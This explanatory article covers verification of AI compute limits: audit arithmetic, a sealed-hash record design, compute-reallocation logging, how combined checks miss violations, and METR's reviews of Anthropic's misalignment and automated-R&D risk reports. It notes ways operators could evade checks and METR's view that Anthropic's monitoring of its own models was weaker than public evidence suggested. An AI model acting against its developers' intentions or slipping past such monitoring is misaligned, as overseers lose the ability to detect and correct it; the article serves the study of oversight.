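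A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If the operator can account for 95% of them, 360,000 remain unexplained. At 40% of top speed, the chips could perform about 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP in those hours, roughly half the limit of 10^24 in the treaty that Scher and colleagues later proposed. Two such months would leave enough unexplained hours to exceed the limit, so a verifier cannot judge each month separately.

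Small violations are the hardest to catch, as with random checks on a provider's replies. A verifier that re-runs one entry in 1,000 will almost certainly catch a violation that requires 10,000 false entries, but has only about a 10% chance of catching one that requires 100.

Finding a data centre that both sides trust is the hardest part, and Scher and Thiergart call it "a tall order". They judge that most of the mechanisms they review need years of research. Greater access can often replace the missing technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but the inspected country would have to let them in and reveal more.

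### Records sealed in advance

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tries to remove the need for chips that both sides trust. It would work as follows:

1. Simple devices on the network cables record the data that the chips exchange.
2. The devices calculate a hash of each record and send only the signed hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the records.
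3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and asks the operator for the matching records.
4. The operator loads them into an isolated computer system at the site, which checks them against the hashes and re-runs the work.
5. The system releases an answer in a form agreed beforehand, such as whether the work used an approved model.

Even a small change to a file changes its hash. This makes a hash a poor way to recognise a model, but it is useful here because the verifier only needs to know that the operator has not altered the record. The operator also can't prepare clean records for the audit, because it has to commit to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will choose.

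No confidential data leaves the site, even in encrypted form. Each side would supply some of the equipment and check the other side's results. If the two sets of equipment gave different results, both sides would know that something was wrong. Cryptographic proofs like those FlashProve produces could eventually replace the isolated system.

The design relies heavily on physical security. Guards or cameras must monitor who enters the data centre and what they touch, sensors must detect radio or sound signals that could carry secrets out, and inspectors must check the cabling. Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to be ready to install within weeks or months. The design has not yet been built, and Cankaya invites specialists to point out its mistakes.

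False alarms are another difficulty. A record may fail a check because of cheating, an error in the checking software or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. If one honest record in a million failed, a system that checked 5 million a day would raise five false alarms daily, and a cheater could dismiss a real alarm as one more malfunction. Cankaya proposes measuring the normal error rate in advance and agreeing on a procedure in which each unexplained failure leads to more disclosure. Operators whose equipment rarely fails would therefore have to reveal less.

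### Counting how a company uses its chips

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) makes a simpler proposal to slow AI development by having companies move computing power from research on more capable models to other work, such as serving customers. In its example, a company that now uses 66% of its compute for capabilities research would reduce this to 20%.

Each company would log every job on its chips, recording the user, chip type, time and, for most jobs, the model. It would sort the jobs into categories and might publish the totals every two weeks. A third-party auditor would check the result. The public would see the share of compute in each category, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and short descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects the company had classed as unrelated to capabilities. The auditor would see far more, including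 the text of many conversations with the models.

The proposal assumes that the company logs all its work, does not secretly use somebody else's chips, and classifies its research honestly. The last assumption may be the weakest, because much safety research also makes models more capable, and Dean and Larsen admit they have no crisp definition of capabilities work.

Companies could begin with ordinary logging software, so this approach is closer to use than the designs that need new devices. But Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, which would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6% even during a slowdown, an estimate based on their own analysis of possible attacks rather than a trial.

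An error of 6% is small beside a fall from 66% to 20%, so the published totals would still show whether a company had slowed down. The same error would be too large for enforcing a limit on single training runs. If the error is a share of all compute, a company with the equivalent of a million H100s running at 40% of top speed could hide about 6 × 10^25 FLOP a month, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for all of GPT-5's training.

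### Combining two checks

Every design has gaps, so most proposals combine several. The benefit depends on whether the checks miss the same violations. Suppose a verifier has two checks, each of which misses 13% of violations, as the simulated power meter did with the best-disguised training runs after a day. If the checks fail independently, both miss about 1.7% of violations (0.13 × 0.13). If the same disguises defeat both, together they still miss 13%.

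Most real pairs will lie somewhere in between. If m is the share that each check misses and r is the correlation between their failures, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical), the share that both miss is

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

| Correlation between failures | Violations that both checks miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% |
| 0.1 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 7.3% |
| 1 | 13% |

Six independent checks of this quality would together miss about one violation in 200,000. That figure is unrealistically low because some violators will find a method that defeats all six. If 2% of them do, the verifier will miss at least 2%, however many similar checks it adds.

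Neither a power meter nor a network tap at a data centre can detect training at an undeclared site, but an engineer who helped build that site could report it. A whistleblower programme may therefore complement the meter better than a tap would, even if the tap catches more violations at declared sites. The programme also reveals less about the operator's legitimate work.

Combining checks also affects false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 sites are cheating, and that each check flags 0.1% of innocent sites, independently of the other. On average, one check alone catches 8.7 cheating sites and flags one innocent site. If the verifier acts when either check raises an alarm, it catches 9.8 and flags two innocent sites. If it acts only when both do, it catches 7.6 and almost never flags an innocent site. A verifier could ask more questions when either check raises an alarm, but accuse a government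 only when both do.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Companies already let some outsiders see evidence that they withhold from the public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published with redactions in August, assesses the risk of the company's models causing a catastrophe by acting against its intentions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted version and published its assessment in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

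The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that one of the safeguards, its monitoring of its models, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

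Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report for their review, which they describe as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. Even so, a veto right weakens such reviews as evidence, because the public might never hear of one that a company had blocked.

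METR had more access and better terms for its next review. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic shared extensive non-public data as well as the private report. Anthropic could again redact confidential information, but METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

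METR's accompanying study estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the study, reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The unreleased models were important evidence, because someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump.

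Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow this progress, and METR said that some of the findings most important to its conclusions about risk were missing from the public version. Readers therefore know the omission matters but must rely on METR's judgement of what the missing evidence means.
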